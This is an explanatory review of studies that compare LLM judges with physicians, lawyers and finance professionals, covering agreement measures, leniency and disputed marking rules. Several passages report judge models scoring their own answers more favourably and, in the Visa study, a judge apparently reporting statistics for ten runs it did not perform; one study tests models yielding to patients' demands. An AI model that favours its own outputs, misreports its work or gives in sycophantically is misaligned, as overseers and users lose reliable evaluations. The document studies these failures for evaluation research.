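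Good overall agreement can also hide larger differences on a small group of questions. The physicians rated the assistant 72.2% accurate overall, and the judge rated it 71.1%. The gap was wider for questions outside the assistant's scope, which it handled properly 57.1% of the time according to the physicians and 64.6% according to the judge. The physicians counted only 77 such questions.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to patients' demands in simulated emergency-care conversations. Two physicians each labelled 95 conversations, and three LLM judges labelled the same conversations by majority vote. On whether the model gave in, the judges' kappa was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other, while the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.936. But the physicians labelled 5 and 10 conversations as "avoidance", and the judges labelled none. The judges counted 53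 appropriate refusals, against the physicians' 47 and 42, so they probably treated evasive replies as refusals.

### Open answers, and why matching a physician may not be enough

An open clinical question can have many good answers, so a judge has no single reference answer to compare a response with. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, instead uses grading criteria that physicians wrote for its 5,000 conversations. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *PatientAgentBench* that only 14% of the criteria can be reused across conversations.

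OpenAI compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians using macro F1. This measure scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other. That result covers only whether an answer met the listed criteria. If an answer contains a dangerous statement that no criterion covers, the judge may have no basis for deducting points.

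The benchmark MedHELM covers a wider range of medical tasks and uses a jury of three models. MedHELM reports an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. By the usual standard, the jury agreed with clinicians as well as another clinician would, or slightly better.

This is weak assurance because the clinicians agreed so little with each other. Their agreement of 0.43 means that less than half of the variation in their scores came from real differences between the answers. One clinician's score would therefore be a poor basis for a hospital's decision, and the jury's score is not much better.

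An LLM judge's errors may also be harder to remove than physicians' errors. If physicians disagree because of individual habits or lapses of attention, averaging several physicians' ratings cancels some of the error. A judge that misses drug interactions will probably miss them in every text, and running it again will not help. Even if it is at least as accurate as one physician, it may therefore be a worse basis for thousands of verdicts.

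Combining different judges could reduce this problem, but Williams and colleagues (2026) found only a limited benefit. They compared how five judges and clinicians evaluated answers to real questions from community health workers. The best judge was equivalent to a human on only four of eleven criteria, and performance varied by language. A developer who looked only at average agreement would not know which criteria the judge could be trusted with.

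Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, in which more than 400 physicians at several centres rated real, de-identified cases. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe the physicians' ratings as substantially different from those of the matched AI evaluators. *Development and Clinical Validation* describes the same evaluators as "directionally aligned" with physicians but less able to capture clinical context. Both descriptions can be true, because a judge can tend to prefer the same answers as physicians and still give them quite different scores.

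### Specialists and leading models on real questions

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested judges on questions that physicians ask at work. They took 620 questions from OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, such as whether oral fluconazole is contraindicated in pregnancy. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered them. In 1,156 blinded comparisons, 149 US physicians chose between pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, comparing them on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

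The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs on the same five criteria, without seeing which system had written each answer. They generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but often disagreed about the order of the other three.

Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

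Four systems make six pairs, so the five criteria make 30 pairs in all. If there are no ties, the average correlations convert to these counts:

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order as the physicians' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Random rankings would match on about 15. With so few systems, the correlations are imprecise, and some of the disagreements mean little. On accuracy, for example, Claude's win rate minus its loss rate was −1.5 percentage points in the physicians' judgments and Gemini's was −2.1, which is practically a tie. Reversing those two would lower a judge's tau as much as reversing two systems far apart in quality.

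GPT-5.5's result is harder to dismiss because the physicians ranked its answers last on all five criteria, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. As a judge, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more favourably than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. A hospital that used it to choose a backup to OpenEvidence could easily have chosen the system the physicians ranked last.

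The physicians were an imperfect standard too, because they agreed only weakly with each other. Their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and only 0.09 on verifiability. The overall ranking can still be reliable despite low agreement on individual pairs, because random differences tend to average out over many comparisons. A preference shared by many physicians would not average out, and they may have shared one for longer answers. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its margin on accuracy was −23.2 points in those comparisons and +2.1 when its answer was longer. Longer answers may have contained more correct detail, or the physicians may have mistaken length for accuracy.

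The choice of questions and physicians may have favoured OpenEvidence. The questions came from its platform, and the company emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Of those emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation. However, the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence also came first among physicians who did not use it, by a smaller margin. The LLM judges had a short prompt, no reference answers and minimal time to reason, so the study does not show how well these models could judge with a more carefully designed prompt.

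### A jury stricter than the clinicians

Vatanparvar and colleagues at Amazon found a different kind of disagreement. *PatientAgentBench* tests AI agents that talk to simulated patients, book appointments and request prescriptions. A jury of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. To check the jury, eight licensed clinicians scored 75 conversations. Three assessed safety, triage and clinical helpfulness, and the other five assessed the rest.

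The main measure was "adjacent agreement", the share of conversations on which two scores differed by no more than one point. Agreement between the jury and the clinicians ranged from 79% for clinical safety to 93% for conversational quality. Agreement among the clinicians ranged from 63% for helpfulness to 93%. Jury-clinician agreement on helpfulness was 80%.

These figures favour the jury in two ways. The researchers compared the jury with the clinicians' average score but compared the clinicians with each other individually. They also used disagreements between the jury and the clinicians to revise the rubrics, so agreement could be lower on conversations not used in the revision.

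Adjacent agreement also doesn't measure systematic differences. A judge that scored every conversation one point below the clinicians would reach 100%. The jury's scores averaged 0.95 points below the clinicians' on clinical safety, 0.67 on workflow accuracy and 0.52 on triage. A score of 3 is a pass, so a gap of almost one point could turn many passes into failures.

Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this strictness desirable because, in their view, the jury is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem. The average difference alone cannot establish that, because a jury could take a point off many harmless conversations and still pass the few dangerous ones. Testing the claim would require identifying the conversations with serious safety faults and counting how many the jury failed.

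The comparison also cannot show whether the jury or the clinicians were right about safety. The jury may have penalised harmless omissions, or the clinicians may have overlooked real risks. Like other agreement studies, this one measures how well a judge could substitute for a particular group of clinicians. Determining who was right would require further expert review of the disputed conversations.

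Judges can be lenient about safety. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, and pooling their verdicts did not improve agreement. A developer cannot assume from another study whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient.

### Do explicit criteria bring agreement?

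*Development and Clinical Validation* argues that some judges do much better than others because judges work well when the task is limited, the rubric is explicit and the prompt contains the relevant clinical evidence. The high agreement on surgical patients' questions and on summaries fits this explanation.

In a 2024 comparison published in 2025, Szymanski and colleagues found low agreement between LLM judges and experts in dietetics and mental health. Those judges are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Another mental-health study, by Park and colleagues, found very little agreement with human raters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) suggests that the Park study's ten-point scale and broad criteria may have caused the disagreement.

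But these studies differ in their models, tasks and raters as well as their criteria, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of explicit wording. Comparing criteria within one study is more informative. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, asked a senior ophthalmologist and a resident to rate 640 model-written answers to questions about eye conditions. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 judged the same answers, with Llama 3.3 70B deciding when they disagreed. The kappas were:

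| Criterion | Judges and ophthalmologist | Judges and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

All three criteria had explicit definitions. An answer was complete if it addressed every medical question the patient had explicitly asked, partly complete if it addressed some, and incomplete if it addressed none. The judges agreed with the doctors much less on completeness than on empathy, even though completeness sounds more objective. Skewed labels do not fully explain the gap, since percent agreement with the ophthalmologist was also lower for completeness, at 73% compared with 90% for both accuracy and empathy.

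The senior ophthalmologist had written the reference answers that the judges used, which may have raised the judges' agreement with the ophthalmologist on accuracy. However, the judges' agreement with the resident was nearly as high.

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test by changing the instructions. Six physicians, three per answer, rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. They rated both whole answers and single sentences. Their agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for single sentences (Randolph's kappa, another chance-corrected measure). Their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

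With GPT-4o as the judge, however, the sentence-level instructions raised agreement with the physicians on some criteria and lowered it on others, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. GPT-4o matched the physicians about as well as they matched each other on correctness and relevance. Even the physicians agreed poorly with each other on whether an answer warned of risks, under both sets of instructions. Bologna and colleagues suggest that this criterion is difficult because the rater has to work out what the answer should have contained.

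Bokov and colleagues made the criteria more explicit. Their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, used a scale of 0 to 3, with a written description of each score, to rate second opinions on difficult published cases. They tuned a separate instruction for each criterion on 80 cases and tested the instructions on cases drawn from another 30. Six physicians supplied the reference ratings.

In the test, the mean absolute error was 0.50 points for management plans and 0.63 for factual accuracy, but 1.07 for clinical safety and 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. An error of 1.67 is very large on this scale, since a judge that gave every conclusion 1.5 could never be more than 1.5 points out. The measure includes a penalty, which may account for part of the error. The criterion for the final conclusion combined clarity, use of evidence, agreement with the known diagnosis and appropriate uncertainty.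 A judge and a physician could easily weigh these differently, even with a description of each score.

Explicit criteria therefore seem to help only up to a point. Judges do best when assessing something present in the text, such as a false statement, an expression of sympathy or a model giving in to a patient. They tend to do worse at detecting omissions or weighing several qualities together. An exception is triage scoring in *PatientAgentBench*, which depended partly on whether the agent had asked enough questions. There the jury reached 84% adjacent agreement with the clinicians, compared with 70% among the clinicians themselves.

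Checklists could make omissions easier to detect, and Bologna and colleagues propose testing checklists for risk warnings. A criterion such as "mentions the interaction with warfarin" gives the judge something specific to look for, and HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria can do the same. But a clinician has to know which warning each question needs and write it down.

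## Studies comparing judges with lawyers and bar examiners

When LLM judges mark exam answers against an official solution, they can agree with legal experts about as closely as the experts agree with each other. They do worse when the marking rules leave a point open. In a Polish study, one LLM judge gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three full-length rulings that the official examiners had given 8 to 37.

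### Swiss law exams

The most favourable result comes from *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 340 exams at the University of Zurich's law faculty. It includes 2,841 open questions in English and German, each with a professor's model answer.

One question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. Under the contract, disputes go either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. Students must say whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act determines the validity of this clause if B starts arbitration against A. According to the reference answer, it does not, because Switzerland's highest court looks only at the parties to the proceedings, and both live in Switzerland. One LLM applied the Act and relied on the wrong article. The LLM judge gave this answer 0.2 out of 1.

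Three judges, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, each score the answer, and the lowest score counts. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the prompt and revised it in a pilot until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's marks. The prompt requires precise citations of statutes and a penalty for anything that is not in the model answer, unless the judge is certain that the addition is legally correct and relevant.

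To check the judge, three legal experts scored the same 50 LLM-written answers from 0 to 10. Between pairs of experts, the average correlation was 0.70 and the average score difference was 1.95 points. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes large score differences more than small ones, was only 0.49. Some experts were probably stricter than others, which would lower weighted kappa but not correlation.

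Fan and colleagues then ran the alternative annotator test with the allowance, ε, set to zero, which is much stricter than the usual 0.2 for experts. They left out each of the three experts in turn, and the judge came closer to the other two than the omitted expert did on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers (68% to 74%).

Some of that success requires little skill. The real judge averaged 71%, but a judge that gave every answer a 3 would have come closer than the omitted expert in about 51% of comparisons, because middle scores are rarely far from any expert's.

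Taking the lowest of three scores also helped. Used alone, GPT-4o came closer in 66% of comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 in 57% and Qwen3-32B in 53%, and neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Qwen3-32B significantly beat any of the experts. GPT-4o scored the answers 1.19 points above the experts' average, so taking the lowest score probably offset some leniency. The same rule would make a panel of strict judges worse. Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 0.39 points below the experts, did better alone (78%) than the three-model panel, but Fan and colleagues chose the panel because it was cheaper and less exposed to any one model's self-preference.

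The experts co-wrote the paper and worked from the same reference answers as the judge. The test therefore measures how well the judge can compare an answer with a professor's solution. It is weaker evidence of whether the judge could assess a legal argument without such a solution.

### German case solutions

German law students learn to solve a case by stating the rule that might apply, defining its elements, applying each element to the facts and drawing a conclusion. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini mark such solutions on ten criteria worth 100 points in total. They converted the points to the German grading scale, which runs from 0 to 18 and has a pass mark of 4.

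The judge and three reviewers each marked the same 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI and one from a model, and the reviewers did not know which was which. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its kappa on whether a solution passed was 0.60. Overall, the judge was neither more lenient nor stricter than the reviewers, with an average difference of 0.01 points out of 100.

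Individual marks were much less exact. The judge was typically 10.8 points, or 2.7 grades, away from the reviewers' average, a large gap on a grading scale where 4 is a pass. The reviewers' own highest and lowest marks for the same solution were also far apart, by 23.9 points on average. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the range across three people is naturally wider than the distance between one judge and an average.

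Such disagreement is normal in German legal grading. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average, and only 42% of grades fell within one point of the exam's average.

The judge's correlation with the reviewers was higher on human-written solutions (0.76) than on model-written ones (0.64). In the alternative annotator test, with an allowance of 0.15, it beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and none on model-written ones. Claude Opus 4.7 also beat three of the five on human-written solutions, while the other four judges beat two or fewer.

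This difference is a concern because benchmarks mostly use judges to mark model-written text, but the evidence for the difference is weak. With only 15 model-written solutions, the correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.87. Each reviewer marked about nine of these solutions on average, too few for a judge to have much chance of beating a reviewer by a statistically significant margin. Even on human-written solutions, the interval for the share of reviewers beaten is 0.15 to 0.95.

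The Swiss experts, by contrast, noticed that the judges' scores matched their own less closely on students' answers than on LLMs' answers. Fan and colleagues give no figures, but suggest that this is because students write concisely under time pressure and the prompt was designed for LLMs' answers. Neither study supports a general rule about which kind of text is easier to judge. A law school could not assume that a judge tested on LLMs' answers would mark its students fairly.

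The judge's comparisons between groups of solutions were more reliable than its individual marks. Using AI raised people's solutions by an average of 15.7 points in the judge's marks and about 14 in the reviewers'. Nagl and colleagues also had five other judges rank the 12 LLM systems in their benchmark, and those rankings correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. The judge therefore seems usable for ranking systems, though judges that miss the same errors would also produce similar rankings. It is too imprecise to decide whether a candidate near the pass mark should pass.

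### Three examiners and 26 judges in Thailand

In the Thai bar study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues published every mark and the marking rules, so readers can see which answers caused the disagreement, which an average agreement figure does not show.

Three examiners qualified to mark for the Thai Bar Council wrote an exam of three questions on partnership and company law. Forty-two people preparing for the bar and eight LLMs took it. The examiners did not know that any candidate was an LLM. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question. The researchers then selected five candidates and asked the other two examiners to mark those candidates' answers as well, which produced 15 essays with marks from all three.

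Next, 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 essays using the same documents. Three of them, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, formed an "anchor panel" that the researchers tested in more detail. Claude 4.6 Opus was also one of the five selected candidates, so it marked three of its own essays.

The Bar Council's regulation has eight tiers, which depend on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. Five of them cover correct conclusions:

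| Reasoning behind a correct conclusion | Tier | Marks out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 4 | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 5 | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 6 | 5–6 |
| Good | 7 | 7–8 |
| Very good | 8 | 9–10 |

The other three tiers are for wrong conclusions. In these tiers, good reasoning can earn 2 to 4 marks, more than a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning can.

The regulation does not say which tier applies when a candidate reaches the correct conclusion but never cites the section of the law that it depends on. Three of the 15 essays had this fault. All three answered the question about the price of the refrigerators, and all three left out the section containing the good-faith exception. They received these marks:

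| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Everyone noticed the omission on the first essay, and each anchor judge named the missing section in its comments on all three essays. The disagreement was about how much the omission mattered. Examiner A treated it as decisive and gave almost no credit, while Examiners B and C accepted that the candidates had explained the substance without citing the section.

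Across all 15 essays, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the anchor judges. Excluding these three essays raised it to 0.73 and 0.79. Almost all of the difference in agreement between the examiners and the judges therefore came from one gap in the regulation.

The higher alpha shows that the judges agreed more closely with each other, but not that they marked better. On the first essay, all three judges compromised on marks in the "acceptable" tier, where none of the examiners had placed it.

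The other 23 judges mostly leaned the same way. Examiner A's average for the three essays was 1.3, while B's was 6.7 and C's was 7.2. Of the 26 judges, 16 had an average between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's marks. Two were above that range and four were slightly below it, with averages between 5 and 6. The researchers count these 22 as taking or approaching the majority reading. Three more judges averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, with an average of 2.3, but it did not do so consistently, as its individual marks were 1, 5.5 and 0.5.

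The 22 judges included large and small models, commercial and open-weight, from many companies. Choosing a more expensive model, or combining models from different companies, would not have recovered the minority reading.

Graders can also give similar marks for different reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three essays between 7.5 and 8, in apparent agreement with B and C, but its comments repeatedly described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, so it seems to have marked the conclusion alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent comments but gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5.

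### Why the best-agreeing judge loses the minority reading

A benchmark builder would normally choose the judge whose marks are closest to the examiners' average. For the three disputed essays, those averages are 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A judge that copied Examiner A exactly would differ from them by 3.7 points on average, and one that copied Examiner B would differ by 1.6 points. The builder would reject the first judge even though its marks matched a qualified examiner's. The alternative annotator test also tends to reject such a judge.

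Selection did not cause the Thai result, however, because the 26 judges leaned towards the majority even though nobody had chosen them for their agreement with these examiners. Choosing the judge that agreed best would make this worse, since it would eliminate GPT-5.4 Nano, the only one that came near the other reading.

Candidates need about half the marks to pass, so an essay with this omission would fail under the strict reading but pass with the anchor judges' marks. If the Bar Council later decided that Examiner A was right, a benchmark that used these judges would have overrated every answer with the same omission.

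The most direct remedy is to fill the gap in the regulation by stating which tier applies when the decisive section is missing. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest looking for such gaps before choosing a judge, then reporting which of the legitimate readings the judges cover. They did not test whether judges would follow an explicit instruction to take the strict reading. They also leave open whether including examples of the minority reading in the prompt, or training the judges further on them, would change the judges' marks.

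The sample is very small. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the interval for the difference between examiners and judges runs from 0.03 to 0.76. The minority reading consists of one examiner's marks on three answers to one question. Having 26 judges does not make up for this, because they all marked the same essays.

Three essays are too few to tell whether Examiner A has a considered view of the regulation or was just strict on this question. The researchers argue that both readings are consistent with the regulation's text. They deliberately kept the examiners from conferring before marking, and a short discussion might have settled the matter. The study shows that close agreement among judges can hide a legal question that divides examiners, but it cannot show how often this happens.

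### Three failed rulings in Poland

The largest disagreement between an LLM judge and legal experts comes from an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, after the human candidates had finished. The written part gives candidates two hours to draft a ruling on an appeal. Unlike the human candidates, the LLMs could use statutes, legal commentary and earlier rulings.

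The exam's official committee marked the three rulings. GPT-4o then marked them as a judge, using criteria from the committee's documentation and the correct legal analysis of the case. In each cell, the committee's mark comes first and the judge's second:

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the ruling (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
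| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Other criteria (20) | 14 / 18 | 12 / 17 | 3 / 17 |
| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

To pass, a candidate must score 50 points and make no fundamental errors. All three LLMs failed both requirements, but the judge gave them marks far above 50. It overrated the rulings by 63 points on average, and almost four-fifths of that excess came from legal provisions and analysis of the facts, the two criteria that depend most on legal knowledge.

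The judge also could not distinguish a poor ruling from a far worse one. Bielik's ruling was dated before the appeal it was deciding, lacked a complete header and contained no real legal interpretation. The committee scored Bielik 29 points below GPT-4.1, but the judge's scores for the two differed by only 3. Correcting for leniency by, for example, subtracting 63 points from every mark would therefore not have fixed the results.

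The committee found different faults in the two better rulings. Claude 4 Sonnet cited articles that do not exist, misidentified the type of signature on the appeal and miscalculated procedural deadlines. GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant case law and invented a legal problem that the facts did not raise. The LLM judge still gave each ruling 28 out of 30 for legal provisions.

GPT-4o had the information to catch some of these errors, because the answer key in its prompt explained how the appeal had been signed and when the deadline expired. But it could not check every cited article against the key, and the marking workflow had no step for looking articles up. According to Karp and colleagues, the judge's comments dealt mainly with surface features. Even the committee members at first thought the rulings looked legally sound, and found the flaws only on closer reading.

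The committee knew that LLMs had written the rulings, which may have made it harsher. Its members said this did not affect their marks because the texts were so much worse than the human candidates'. Even a strong prejudice would hardly account for a difference of 63 points, and it could not explain why the LLM judge scored the rulings so similarly. The committee gave one agreed set of marks, so it is unknown how much its members' individual marks would have differed.

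The title makes a claim about LLM judges in general, but the study tested only one, on three texts from one case. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, but the model alone cannot explain the failure, because it overrated the Swiss answers by only about 1.2 points out of 10. In the Swiss study, GPT-4o scored how much of a reference answer each response reproduced, using a prompt piloted with lawyers. In the Polish study, it graded complete rulings on broad qualities such as the soundness of the reasoning. Either the prompt or the type of text could have caused the failure, and neither study varied them separately.

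### Citations, jurisdictions and reasoned disagreement

Legal texts depend on citations, but the experts who marked the Swiss answers often found plausible references to laws and court decisions that did not exist. Karp and colleagues cite a study that also found hallucinations in commercial legal research tools, at rates between 17% and 33%.

An LLM judge that sees only the text and a model answer must rely on its training to recognise a false citation, unless the model answer covers the point. Ordinary software could check each citation more reliably by looking it up in a database of statutes and rulings, but none of the judges in these four studies had such a tool. A lookup would show only whether the provision exists, and someone would still have to decide whether it applies to the case and was in force at the relevant time.

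The model answer can also be out of date. The Zurich exams date from 2016 to 2023, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the law behind some questions may have changed since. In those cases the judge would penalise an answer for stating the current law.

Results from one jurisdiction are also weak evidence about another, because marking rules differ as much as the law does. The German rubric gives most of its points for the four steps of a case solution, so a good answer in another country's style could lose many of them. Nagl and colleagues warn against applying their scores to other legal systems. Language may matter too. In the Swiss data, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts was 0.92 on English questions and 0.76 on German ones. But only 13 of the 50 questions were in English, the difference in scoring errors was not statistically significant, and the two sets came from different exams.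 The lower figure may reflect harder law rather than the German language.

Two lawyers can disagree without either being wrong. Some of the Zurich model answers therefore mark a point "+/−" if a student may argue either way, provided the argument is sound. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to respect these marks. The model answer to the arbitration question likewise uses the label "disputed" for the rule that only the parties to the proceedings count. A student who argued well for the opposite view might deserve credit, but a judge that only looks for matches with the model answer would probably not give it.

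On the Swiss answers, LLM judges tended to differ most from the experts where the experts disagreed with each other. One LLM judge is therefore a poor substitute for several experts on a disputed point, and the average of the experts' marks is a poor target for the judge to match. Keeping each expert's mark and comments would at least show that the point has more than one reading.

### From exam answers to legal practice

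Exams make a judge's task easier than it would be in a law firm. The examiner has fixed the facts, knows which legal issues they raise and has written a solution, which the judges in all four studies received. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld it from the anchor panel, the judges' alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Alpha measures only how far the judges agreed with each other, but the drop suggests that they had relied heavily on the official answer.

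Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30 as a candidate in the Thai exam, the lowest total of the eight LLMs. When it judged the essays, its marks had a correlation of 0.75 with Examiner C's, slightly higher than the 0.72 for Claude 4.6 Opus, which had scored 20 in the exam. With the official answer in the prompt, a model that did poorly on the exam could still rank the essays much as an examiner did. This result may not apply to a lawyer checking a draft opinion for a client, who has no official answer to supply.

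Karp and colleagues point out that an exam describes the relevant facts clearly and often leaves out irrelevant ones, whereas in a real appeal someone has to extract the relevant facts from a collection of documents. An LLM judge that reads only the draft would not detect that it had left out an important document.

Exam marking also lets good work offset a serious mistake. A student who miscalculates a deadline can lose two points and earn them back with a good analysis of the facts, but a client who misses the deadline may lose the case however good the rest of the argument is. The Polish exam's rule that a fundamental error means failure is closer to practice, but none of the four studies measured how often an LLM judge detects such errors.

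Exam results are therefore better for ruling out an LLM judge than for approving one. A judge that misses serious legal errors even when its prompt contains the correct analysis is unlikely to find them without it, but marking exams well shows only that a judge can compare an answer with a solution. Nagl and colleagues state that their judge is not validated for grading students or for use in legal practice.

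Checks on formal requirements may be a more realistic use. In a separate part of the Polish project, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees from 101 cases before the Chamber, with an average accuracy of about 98%. The task was extraction rather than judging. Only about 4% of the appeals were late, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how many late appeals the model would catch. But each answer was a date, a number or a yes or no, which a lawyer can quickly check against the file.

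## Studies comparing judges with finance professionals and transaction records

There is less public evidence on LLM judges in finance than in medicine or law, but payment companies hold records that show how risky different merchants turned out to be. The most detailed study, from Visa, used such records and a panel of experts. Its five LLM judges scored texts about merchant risk 0.46 points higher than the experts did on a 10-point scale. Other studies had judges grade finance answers against detailed criteria, with mixed results. Judges also did poorly at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves, unless someone gave them the correct answer.

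### Five texts about merchant risk

In the Visa study (February 2026), Wang and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Sonar to describe five levels of merchant risk. For each level, each model named three example merchant categories and wrote a short rationale covering business stability, regulation, fraud, returns and chargebacks (payments reversed after a customer disputes them). Claude put grocery stores at the lowest level and pawn shops at the highest. The models had a public list of category names but no transaction data.

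Each model then scored all five texts, including its own, both with the models' names shown and with the names replaced by "Expert 1" to "Expert 5". The researchers report the average of ten scoring runs for each pair of judge and text in each condition.

The ten runs may not have been separate. The published prompt instructs the judge to carry out all ten and report the mean and standard deviation, and a model can write plausible statistics without carrying out the runs. At least one result cannot have come from ten runs that followed the rubric. Completeness is scored out of 25, with one point for each of five topics at each of five levels, and then rescaled to 10, so every score must be a multiple of 0.4. Ten such scores averaging 9.8 have a standard deviation of at least 0.2, but GPT-5.1 reported 0.07 for Claude's text. The small standard deviations are therefore weak evidence that the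 judges were consistent.

A judge can also fail at simple counting. Gemini's text covers all five topics at every level, so it should score 10 for completeness. Four judges gave it between 9.4 and 10, but Perplexity gave it 7.4.

### Consensus deviation

To find out which judges were unusually generous or harsh, Wang and colleagues compared each judge with the others:

consensus deviation = the judge's score for a text − the mean of all other judges' scores for that text

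GPT-5.1 gave its own text 8.80. The other four judges gave the same text 9.32, 9.16, 8.80 and 9.26, which average 9.135. GPT-5.1's deviation was therefore 8.80 − 9.135, or about −0.33.

Leaving the judge out of the average avoids comparing its score partly with itself. If the average included GPT-5.1's own score, it would be 9.07 and the deviation would shrink to −0.27. With five judges, including a judge's own score always reduces its deviation by a fifth.

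The measure cannot detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge had scored the text two points higher, all five deviations would be unchanged. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, proposes a different check for cases without a reliable benchmark. It tests whether a model can reconstruct a passage from its labels without changing the meaning.

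The next table shows how each judge scored its own text. It also shows the judge's average deviation on the other four texts, calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Own text, names shown | Own text, names hidden | Other four texts, names shown | Own text compared with experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.27 | +0.20 |
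| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | −0.06 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +0.14 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.14 | +1.14 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude scored the other texts almost as harshly as their own, so most of the self-criticism that Wang and colleagues describe is general strictness. Gemini and Grok scored the other texts only slightly generously and their own much more generously, which looks more like self-preference, unless their texts had merits that the other judges missed.

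Hiding the names reduced the judges' deviations on their own texts by 25.8% on average, and none changed direction. This figure is a poor measure of the names' effect, because a deviation also changes when the other judges change their scores. Claude gave its own text 9.08 with and without names, and its deviation halved only because the others' average fell. Grok's score for its own text rose slightly when its name was hidden, yet its deviation shrank. A model may also recognise its own style without seeing its name.

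Three of the 25 total scores given with names shown also contain arithmetic errors, differing from the average of their five criteria by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Correcting them would not change the direction of any judge's deviation on its own text.

### The experts' scores

Twenty-six professionals from a major payment network scored the same texts on the same criteria, without knowing which model had written each one. Their average scores were 8.88 for Claude's text, 8.81 for GPT-5.1's, 8.20 for Gemini's, 8.05 for Grok's and 7.73 for Perplexity's. The judges' average scores gave the same ranking, but the judges scored higher than the experts in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and text.

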